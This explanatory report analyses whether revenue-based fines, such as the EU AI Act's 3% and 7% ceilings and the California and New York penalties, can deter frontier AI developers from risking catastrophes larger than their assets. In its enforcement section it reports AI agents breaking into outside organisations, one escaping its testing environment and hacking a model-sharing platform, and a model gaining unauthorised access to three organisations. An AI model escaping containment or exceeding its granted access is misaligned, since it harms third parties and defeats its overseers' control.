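# Revenue-Based Fines and Catastrophic AI Harms Larger Than a Company's Assets

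## Why is a harm larger than the company a problem for fines?

A revenue-based fine is a penalty whose size or upper limit is a percentage of the offending company's yearly revenue. Legislators like such fines because a fixed sum that would ruin a small firm may be trivial to a large one. European data protection and competition law both use them, and the European Union now applies them to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The largest fine these companies can face for a breach is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

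For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. The disasters that worry many AI researchers would cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two past disasters for comparison, Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The fine would be about 1% of the first figure and less than a hundredth of 1% of the second. Someone might use an AI system to wreck infrastructure on a larger scale than the hurricane did, or to release a worse virus, and Friedman doubts that any single AI company could cover the loss.

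A fine does not have to match the harm, because its purpose is to leave a company worse off for breaking the rule. Repaying the victims is a separate task. When the harm exceeds the company's assets, whether a fine can still serve that purpose depends mostly on when the duty to pay arises and what the company owns then.

### Fines, damages and costs that fall on outsiders

A fine is money that a public authority or a court orders a lawbreaker to pay, normally to the state, while damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to whoever suffered the harm. Most damages claims outside contract disputes fall under tort law, which covers harms such as car accidents, medical malpractice and defective products. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that ordinary "compensatory" damages should, in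 theory, leave the victim indifferent between being injured and receiving the money, and never being injured at all. A fine does not have this aim, so its amount may reflect the gravity of the breach or the size of the company, and the victims may receive none of it.

One disaster can lead to both a fine and compensation claims. The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 killed eleven workers and spilled oil along more than 1,300 miles of the US Gulf coast. According to Fortune (2015), the oil company BP's settlement with the authorities included a $5.5 billion penalty for violating the Clean Water Act, a separate $7.1 billion for claims over damage to natural resources, and $4.9 billion for the five Gulf states.

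Economists justify both kinds of payment with the idea of an external cost, which is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it. If an AI company sells a product to a customer and the product injures a third person, neither the seller nor the buyer bears that loss, and the price does not reflect it. The company will then take too little precaution, meaning anything costly it does to make harm less likely or less severe. Making the company pay for the injury shifts the loss to it, and the prospect of paying deters carelessness before anyone is hurt. According to Weil, this works best where a harm is concentrated, as when a driver hits a pedestrian. For exhaust fumes, which harm many people slightly, a tax on fuel may work better than millions of lawsuits.

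Economists usually say that a company should keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Weil described the same standard to AXRP, saying that developers should be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

The law generally limits what creditors can collect from an AI developer to what the developer owns. A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. Under the rule of limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot make them pay the company's remaining debts. When a company's debts exceed its assets, a bankruptcy court divides the assets, usually paying lenders who hold security over the company's property before disaster victims. Lawyers and economists use the term judgment-proof for anyone who owns too little to pay the full damages a court may order. Whether a company is judgment-proof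 depends on the size of those damages, so a company with $50 billion could pay the damages in every ordinary lawsuit it faces and still be judgment-proof against a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

Friedman identifies two problems that arise when a harm exceeds a company's assets. Victims aren't fully compensated, and the company has too little reason to prevent the harm, because its liability is in effect limited to what it can pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which founded the formal study of the subject, illustrates the second problem with the example of someone who has $30,000 and so treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. The two problems need separate remedies, since a government fund could compensate every victim in full without making the company any more careful.

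A developer that could pay for a disaster might still cut corners to beat a rival to market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists inability to pay as one of several reasons companies take too little care, along with competitive races, overconfidence and the hope of a government rescue.

### Three sizes of harm

"Larger than the company" covers very different situations, and it helps to sort harms by who could pay for them afterwards.

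Some very large harms are still within a company's means, as Deepwater Horizon was for BP. Marine Technology News put BP's total costs at around $65 billion, after the final claims came in about seven times higher than the company had expected. BP took another $1.7 billion charge for those claims, and its shares fell 2% that day. The Clean Water Act penalty made up about a twelfth of the total. The textbook account roughly holds here, because BP and, through it, its owners bore the loss, and other oil companies could see what a blowout costs.

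Other harms exceed the company's assets, but a functioning state can still pay, perhaps with some help from insurers. After the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant, its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not have met the claims from its own funds. Yamamoto (2022), in *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster*, reported that ¥12.1 trillion, about $82 billion, had been spent out of an estimated ¥21.5 trillion, a government figure that includes compensation and dismantling the reactors. The amount spent by 2022 was not much larger than BP's, but TEPCO was less able to pay.

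Japan lent TEPCO the money to compensate victims. According to RNA News, the government borrows from private financial institutions and issues bonds, a state-backed body passes the funds to TEPCO, and TEPCO and other power companies repay the state through regular contributions. The Japan Times (2018) put the bonds at ¥13.5 trillion and described the loans as interest-free. By May 2023 the state-backed body had provided ¥10.8 trillion, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2023). Victims therefore received money that TEPCO did not have, and TEPCO stayed in business, but utilities that had not caused the accident shared the repayment.

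Private insurance would not have covered a loss of that size. Weil believes policies currently top out at around $10 billion. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, calculated that such a policy covers about a thousand deaths, since US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million. Above that level, only the state is left to pay, and Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments have long acted as insurers of last resort. Governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue a vital industry or its victims, because companies know that a government would probably break that promise after a disaster.

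There are also harms that nobody can pay for. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the two clearest cases: human extinction, which leaves no one to bring a lawsuit, and a catastrophe that destroys the legal system, which leaves no court to hear one. Weil groups these with merely uninsurable disasters, such as an accident that kills a million people, because in all of them the victims cannot recover most of their loss from the company. That grouping is right for compensation from the company, but it hides a difference that matters for prevention. A state that expects to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to charge companies in advance or to make them safer. Trout points out that this reason disappears for existential risks, because a government is judgment-proof against those too.

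Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. At $10 million a life, the death of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it carries an expected cost of $80 billion, more than BP's whole bill. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median estimate of the probability of an extinction-level event was far higher, at 5%. Someone who thinks such an event is practically impossible will think most of the expected harm comes from disasters that a company or a state could pay for, and will worry less about the limits of payment after the fact.

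### Paying for the breach or paying for the harm

The discussion so far concerns payments owed after a disaster, but a fine can be imposed before one. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses the example of a hotel that must by law install sprinklers. Under a breach-based penalty, which punishes breaking a safety rule regardless of the outcome, the authorities fine the hotel for operating without sprinklers even if no fire breaks out. Under harm-based liability, the hotel owes nothing until a fire injures its guests. The EU's fines on AI developers are breach-based, and a developer can be fined for failing to supply information properly when the Commission requests it.

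A harm larger than the company directly undermines harm-based liability, because the company owes damages only after the harm, when it may be bankrupt. After the worst catastrophes, it would never have to pay. The problem affects a breach-based penalty less directly. The authority can collect the penalty while the company is solvent and the courts are open, and the penalty only has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the rule.

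In an example from Shavell, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and carries a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so preventing the act is better for society. If the law makes the person pay only when the harm occurs, it deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels a benefit of 50. If the law instead imposes a certain penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. This gap widens as the harm becomes rarer. With a 1% chance of a harm of 10,000, the expected harm is the same, but the person would need assets of 5,000 for harm-based liability to deter the act, and still only 50 for the penalty on the act to do so.

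The word "certain" matters in that example because real authorities miss breaches. They also have to know which acts to forbid. Shavell argues that sanctions for harm have the advantage when the state does not know how dangerous an act is, because the harm itself is evidence of danger. For example, an authority that cannot tell how likely people are to step on an exposed live wire will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving it there. Harm-based sanctions can also be cheaper to run, since most risky acts end without an accident and need no proceedings.

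Weil argues that even the leading AI laboratories do not know how to build reliably safe systems, so a regulator cannot write down the steps that would make one safe, and a developer could follow every rule and still cause a disaster. Liability leaves the developer to work out what safety requires. Weil does not object to rules as long as they do not replace the right to sue.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The choice is hard for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, because these considerations conflict. The developer usually knows more about the risk than the regulator, which favours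 liability. But it could not pay for the worst outcomes and might never be sued over them, which favours rules backed by penalties.

### A running example

A hypothetical frontier developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $50 billion. Each year, its work has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, twenty times its net assets. The developer could not pay that sum, though a state perhaps could.

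Suppose the company could test every new model for longer and tighten its security. This would cost $0.5 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Because the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in harm, the precaution would prevent an expected $5 billion in harm a year, ten times its cost. In most years the spending would have no visible effect, because there would have been no catastrophe anyway.

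The example assumes that everyone knows the odds, but in reality nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to within half a percentage point. It also leaves out conscience, reputation and the developers' own wish to stay alive, all of which may influence a real company. The precaution is clearly worth its price to society, so the question is which rules would make a developer without those motives buy it.

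## What fines can AI developers face today?

The European Union could fine the hypothetical developer up to $1.2 billion for neglecting the risks of its models, while California could fine it at most $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law. Both penalties apply when a developer breaches the law. In early December 2026, the US federal government still had no fine specifically for frontier developers, though senators, the White House and at least one developer had proposed ways to police them.

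### The EU's ceiling for model developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is trained software that can perform a wide range of tasks, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law nicknamed the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The amendments did not change Article 101, which governs fines on "providers" of general-purpose models. Providers are the companies that develop these models and put them on the market.

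Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignores a request for information or documents, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- denies the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate

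The rules are strictest for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks". These risks arise from a model's most powerful capabilities and could damage public health, security or society as a whole.

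The Commission could fine a developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a virus, even if nobody used the model that way. But a developer that met every duty would owe no fine after a disaster, and the victims would have to rely on damages claims.

The Act sets no formula for the amount. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider has made to the Commission or by signing a code of practice. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it. The listed factors do not include the provider's profit from the breach or the chance that the breach would have gone unnoticed, though both are central to whether a fine deters.

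The maximum fine of 3% of revenue equals 2.4% of the hypothetical developer's net assets, so the company could pay it and stay in business. The same fine equals 0.12% of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The percentage applies to revenue from the preceding financial year, which helps companies that grow quickly. If the developer's revenue had doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be 3% of the earlier figure, or $0.6 billion.

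Fines are one of several enforcement tools, according to the explanatory note in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### A higher ceiling for lesser dangers

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three tiers of fines for AI systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The maximum fine for practices that the Act prohibits outright is 7% of worldwide yearly revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

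These tiers also apply to frontier developers, because they sell chatbots and other systems as well as models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over most systems that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office can impose Article 99 fines on these developers.

Oddly, a less dangerous breach can carry a higher maximum fine under the two articles. Suppose the hypothetical developer released an image generator without reasonable safeguards against producing intimate images of real people. If such images were a foreseeable result, the release would be a prohibited practice, and the maximum fine would be $2.8 billion. If the same company failed to assess whether its most capable model could help someone start a pandemic, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. Legislators seem to have ranked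 breaches by how objectionable the conduct is, so failing to manage a risk ranks below violating a ban, however large the risk. For a catastrophe, though, the difference matters little, because even the higher fine is less than 0.3% of a $1 trillion loss.

Misleading the authorities is the exception to this ranking. Article 101 applies its full 3% to a provider that gives the Commission false information about a model, three times the percentage for false information about a system. A regulator that depends on developers to learn about the risk has good reason to punish false information heavily.

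Harm matters more under Article 99, but only in setting the amount of the fine. Authorities must consider, where appropriate, how many people were affected and the damage they suffered. They also look at the company's size, the money it gained or saved through the breach, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the breach itself. They must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, so a company that breaks several laws at once would probably not owe all the maximum fines added together.

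The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which build up daily until a company complies with an order. These apply to AI systems, for example when a developer refuses an inspection or ignores a binding order to correct a fault. The limit appears to be 5% of average daily revenue, though the wording is awkward. For the hypothetical developer, that is about $5.5 million a day, so the payments would pass $1.2 billion after about 220 days. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" for models but sets no rate.

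The table gives the ceilings for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, including the two state laws described below.

| Law | Breach | Legal ceiling | Ceiling for the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Rules for general-purpose models | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices | 7% of revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | $2.8 billion |
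| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Most other duties for AI systems | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading information about AI systems | 1% of revenue or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | $400 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 75c | Continued refusal to comply with certain orders about AI systems | 5% of average daily revenue, for each day | About $5.5 million a day |
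| California, SB 53 | Transparency, reporting and safety-framework duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Small companies and companies without revenue

For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 caps fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, rather than the higher. The Omnibus extended this relief, except for prohibited practices, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category.

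Article 101 contains no such relief. A start-up with yearly revenue of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for an ordinary breach involving an AI system. If it developed a general-purpose model and broke the rules for such models, the maximum would be €15 million, or one and a half times its yearly revenue. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum, since it has to keep fines proportionate.

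A frontier developer can also have very little revenue. A young company might raise €10 billion from investors and spend it on training a powerful model before it sells anything. The 3% limit exceeds the fixed sum only when revenue is above €500 million, so this company could be fined at most €15 million, or 0.15% of the money it had raised. Revenue can be a poor guide to both a company's assets and the danger of what it builds.

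### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a provider work through how the provider assesses and reduces risk. It uses its formal powers, including fines, when those talks are not enough.

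The AI Office quickly began using its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than thirty recipients, and that some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models while others concerned copyright and transparency.

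The safety requests followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into outside organisations. When asked about the incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

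Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. One difficulty is that the European Commission's power to fine under Article 101 depends on the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer whose unreleased model escapes during a test could argue that Article 101 does not apply to that model. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could not fine the developer for the escape under that article.

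Providers must notify the Commission while they are still developing an advanced model, which suggests that some duties begin before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other models on the market, so they are providers in any case, and they could also be fined for giving the Commission a misleading reply. But if the duties are held to begin only at release, the Act's fines would miss some of the most dangerous situations, because a developer can run its most capable model internally long before selling it.

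The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 by early December 2026, and the procedure makes a quick fine unlikely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and, on request, give the provider access to its file. The regulation also lets investigators demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the investigators' activity. These powers should make some breaches easier to find, particularly where a developer's own tests have understated a model's abilities.

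The Digital Services Act, a related law, is a rough guide to the timing. It began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### Fixed sums in California and New York

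California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They can be fined for failing to publish the required safety documents, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious safety incident or departing from their own published safety framework.

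New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

A fixed fine becomes a smaller share of a company's revenue as the company grows. For a developer that has just reached California's $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. For the hypothetical developer, it is 0.0025%, or 13 minutes of revenue. A prosecutor could try to count several violations in one episode, but matching the EU's ceiling for models would take 1,200 violations, each fined at the maximum.

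SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The largest penalty for one violation is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that the law treats as catastrophic. California's legislators may have expected publicity to deter developers more than the penalty, since a developer that breaks a published safety promise risks embarrassment as well as a lawsuit.

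### Federal proposals in the United States

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would suit breach-based penalties, but a developer would have little to lose by offering weak proof unless the final bill attached a sanction to doing so.

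Anthropic has shown lawmakers a bill it drafted. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing Politico, says the bill relies on court orders. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

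Such a court order could cost a developer far more than California's penalty, since a suspended model earns nothing. But it would apply only when disaster was already close, so it would give a developer little reason to fix a fault that made a catastrophe slightly more likely over several years. The draft bill would also override some state rules on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. The California and New York penalties largely enforce these kinds of duties, so the bill could remove some existing fines.

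The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that it would work better, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It warned of consequences for those that did not, but named no penalty.

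Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough for this purpose. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave an agent its instructions. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day.

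Making it easier to sue a developer would raise what it expects to pay for harms it can afford, but would do much less about a catastrophe whose damages it could not pay.

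## How large must a fine be to deter?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Such a company would treat a one-in-four chance of a $4 billion fine the same as a guaranteed $1 billion fine. Economists use this comparison to calculate both the fine that makes a company pay for the harm it causes and the fine that makes breaking the rule unprofitable. For catastrophic risks, one of these fines can be many times larger than the other.

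### Matching the harm

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, began the modern theory of deterrence by treating offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain from an offence against what they expect to lose. If the authorities could catch every offender at no cost, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. Like a tax on pollution, this fine would deter only people who gain less from the offence than they would have to pay.

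Authorities miss some offences, so the fine has to be larger than the harm. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the formula *f* = *h* / *p*, where *f* is the fine, *h* is the harm and *p* is the detection probability, the chance that the authorities find, prove and penalise a breach. In an example from *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a harm of $1,000 and a detection probability of 25% call for a fine of $4,000, because the expected fine is then $1,000, equal to the harm.

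When an act only creates a risk, *h* is the expected harm. For the hypothetical developer that skips its $0.5 billion precaution, *h* is $5 billion a year. With a 25% chance of detection, the formula gives a fine of $20 billion, which is half the developer's yearly revenue and 40% of its net assets. This is far above any ceiling on fines now in force.

The formula also doesn't include the offender's income. Becker argued that fines should depend on the harm and not on who caused it, so a large company and a small one would pay the same for the same damage. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who worked out much of the theory in the eighteenth century, thought fixed fines were highly unequal and wanted each fine to be a set share of the offender's fortune. Revenue-based fines follow Bentham on this point.

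### Removing the gain

A regulator that wants every developer to obey a rule can often use a much smaller fine. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, suppose a $700 precaution would have prevented the $1,000 harm and the law requires it. A $4,000 fine would make the developer comply, but so would any fine above $2,800, because a 25% chance of paying it has an expected cost of more than $700. In general, the fine only has to exceed *g* / *p*, where *g* is the developer's gain from breaking the rule.

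Becker's theory reaches the same conclusion. If every offence causes more harm than the offender gains, and punishing offenders costs little, society loses least when penalties are high enough to stop all offences. Above that level, the exact size of the fine does not matter, because nobody pays it.

The hypothetical developer saves $0.5 billion by skipping the precaution. At 25% detection, the fine must therefore exceed $2 billion to remove that gain, which is a tenth of what the harm formula gives and 0.2% of the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the harm formula would give $40 billion, but the fine needed to remove the gain would still be $2 billion. Becker warned that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. His warning holds for fines that have to match the harm, but a fine that the authority imposes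 before any harm occurs only has to be large enough to remove the gain.

If the fine is set to remove the developer's gain, the regulator does not have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe, but it does have to know that the precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a badly written rule demanded a $0.5 billion precaution that prevented only $0.1 billion of expected harm. The harm formula would set the fine at $0.4 billion, and the developer would sensibly ignore the rule and accept an expected fine of $0.1 billion. A fine large enough to remove the gain would force the developer to waste money on the precaution. This approach therefore depends on good rules, and good rules for frontier models are hard to write.

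Regulators can also enforce a rule only where inspectors can check compliance. Polinsky and Shavell describe a factory that must install a scrubber to clean its exhaust. Inspectors can easily see whether the scrubber is there, but not how well the factory maintains it, so the owner has too little reason to maintain it. A developer could similarly run every test on the regulator's list in a way that made its model look harmless, and no fine for skipping tests, however large, would deter that.

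The regulator also has to estimate the gain, and small errors can cause large losses. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of a court that underestimates an offender's $1,000 gain and orders the offender to pay only $950. The offender still profits by $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. In a simulation where gains and harms both ranged from $1 to $100, errors of up to $1 reduced social welfare by 32% when the penalty was based on the gain, and by less than 1% when it was based on the harm.

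That objection is strong when the fine equals the estimated gain, but setting the fine well above the estimate largely answers it. In the running example, any fine from just over $2 billion up to $20 billion would deter the breach without exceeding what the harm formula allows. A regulator could overestimate the developer's saving tenfold and still set a fine within that range.

### What the EU's ceilings could deter

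The $2 billion threshold is 5% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, which is between the EU's 3% and 7% ceilings. The 3% ceiling, for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, limits the fine to $1.2 billion. With a 25% chance of paying it, the expected fine is $0.3 billion, so skipping the precaution saves the developer $0.2 billion on average. The 7% ceiling applies to prohibited practices, not to neglecting catastrophic risk. If it did apply, the largest fine would be $2.8 billion and the expected fine would be $0.7 billion, so the precaution would be cheaper.

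A breach is no longer profitable once the probability of detection reaches the gain divided by the fine. This break-even probability is about 42% under the 3% ceiling and about 18% under the 7% ceiling. Both figures make the law look like a stronger deterrent than it is, because they assume that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine.

Whether a 42% detection probability is realistic depends on how often an authority discovers breaches and how often it then succeeds in imposing a fine. Polinsky and Shavell multiply these two chances, so if both are 50%, the detection probability is 25%. To reach 42% with the same success rate in imposing fines, the authority would have to discover about 83% of breaches. For comparison, Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s, when police made an arrest for about 14% of burglaries and the tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual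 returns. A regulator watching a few dozen developers should do better than one watching millions of taxpayers, but a skipped safety test leaves no victim to report it.

Developers will also act on their own estimate of the chance of paying a fine, which may be wrong. No fines have been imposed under Article 101, so they can only guess. A developer that puts its chance of paying at 10% will skip the precaution unless the fine exceeds $5 billion.

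If fines had no ceiling, an authority could make up for weak detection by raising them. Polinsky and Shavell show that raising a fine from $4,000 to $10,000 lets the state cut the chance of detection from 25% to 10% and save on enforcement, while the expected fine stays at $1,000. An authority that already imposes the maximum fine can strengthen deterrence only by catching more offenders.

An authority can find breaches at low cost by reducing the fine for companies that report themselves. Under the 7% ceiling, it could charge a developer that confesses $0.6 billion. The developer would have a reason to confess, because it would otherwise expect to pay $0.7 billion, and it would still lose money on the breach, which saved it $0.5 billion. Early reports also allow someone to fix the danger, as Polinsky and Shavell note of toxic leaks. But a discount cannot make fines deter if the ceiling is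 too low. Under the 3% ceiling, a developer would confess only if the reduced fine were below $0.3 billion, and the breach would still leave it more than $0.2 billion better off.

*The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) also points out that a ceiling based on total revenue exposes a diversified company to larger fines than a specialised one for the same offence. If a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion trained the same model as the hypothetical developer and skipped the same precaution, its maximum fine would be $12 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected fine would be $3 billion, six times the saving. The 3% ceiling would therefore deter the conglomerate but not the specialised developer, although the danger to the public is the same.

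Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. Among companies the Commission punished for forming cartels, Bageri and colleagues found one with revenue about 6 times its profit and another with revenue 117 times its profit. A fine of 3% of revenue would equal about a sixth of the first company's yearly profit and three and a half years of the second company's profit.

### Late fines and long breaches

A company that skips a precaution saves money immediately, but investigations and appeals can delay the fine for years. Stigler (1974) assumes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that professional criminals compare the present value of their expected gains and losses, as people do when choosing an occupation. Present value is what a future payment is worth today, given what the money could earn in the meantime.

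Suppose the hypothetical developer pays its fine eight years after the breach and discounts future payments at 10% a year. A $1.2 billion fine is then worth about $0.56 billion at the time of the breach, and the break-even detection probability rises from 42% to about 89%. Under the 7% ceiling, it rises from 18% to about 38%. At 25% detection, the fine would have to exceed $4.3 billion instead of $2 billion. Revenue growth can offset some or all of this effect if the ceiling depends on revenue in the year before the decision. If revenue grows by 10% a year, the largest possible fine grows as fast as discounting reduces its value.

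These figures compare one fine with one year's saving, but the longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more the developer saves. Bageri and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of cartels, which collect their extra profits until the authorities stop them. A developer that skipped the precaution for three years would save $1.5 billion. If the Commission treated the whole period as one breach, the developer would be $0.3 billion ahead even if a fine at the 3% ceiling were certain. Under the 7% ceiling, the savings would exceed the maximum fine in the sixth year.

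A longer breach gives the authorities more chances to discover it. With a 25% chance of detection each year, a formula Stigler uses for repeated crimes gives a 58% chance of at least one detection in three years. Under the 3% ceiling, the expected fine over those three years would still be too small to deter the breach. It would be about $0.7 billion, while the developer would save about $1.2 billion on average, even if it had to start buying the precaution as soon as the authorities caught it.

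### The value of a lead

A developer that skips a precaution may gain more from launching early than from the money it saves. Longer testing delays a launch, and a developer that launches before its rivals may win customers who never leave. Suppose that launching earlier brings the hypothetical developer an extra $1 billion in profit. The total gain from the breach is then $1.5 billion, and at a 25% chance of detection the fine must exceed $6 billion, or 15% of revenue, to deter it.

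The table shows the lowest detection probability at which the breach stops paying, assuming a single fine at the ceiling.

| Gain from the breach | When the company pays | 3% ceiling ($1.2 billion) | 7% ceiling ($2.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion saved | At once | 42% | 18% |
| $0.5 billion saved | After eight years | 89% | 38% |
| $0.5 billion saved and a $1 billion lead | At once | Breach pays even at 100% | 54% |
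| $0.5 billion saved and a $1 billion lead | After eight years | Breach pays even at 100% | Breach pays even at 100% |

A much smaller lead could also make the breach profitable. At 25% detection, the expected fine at the 7% ceiling exceeds the developer's saving by only $0.2 billion, less than two days of the company's revenue, so any lead worth more than that would be enough.

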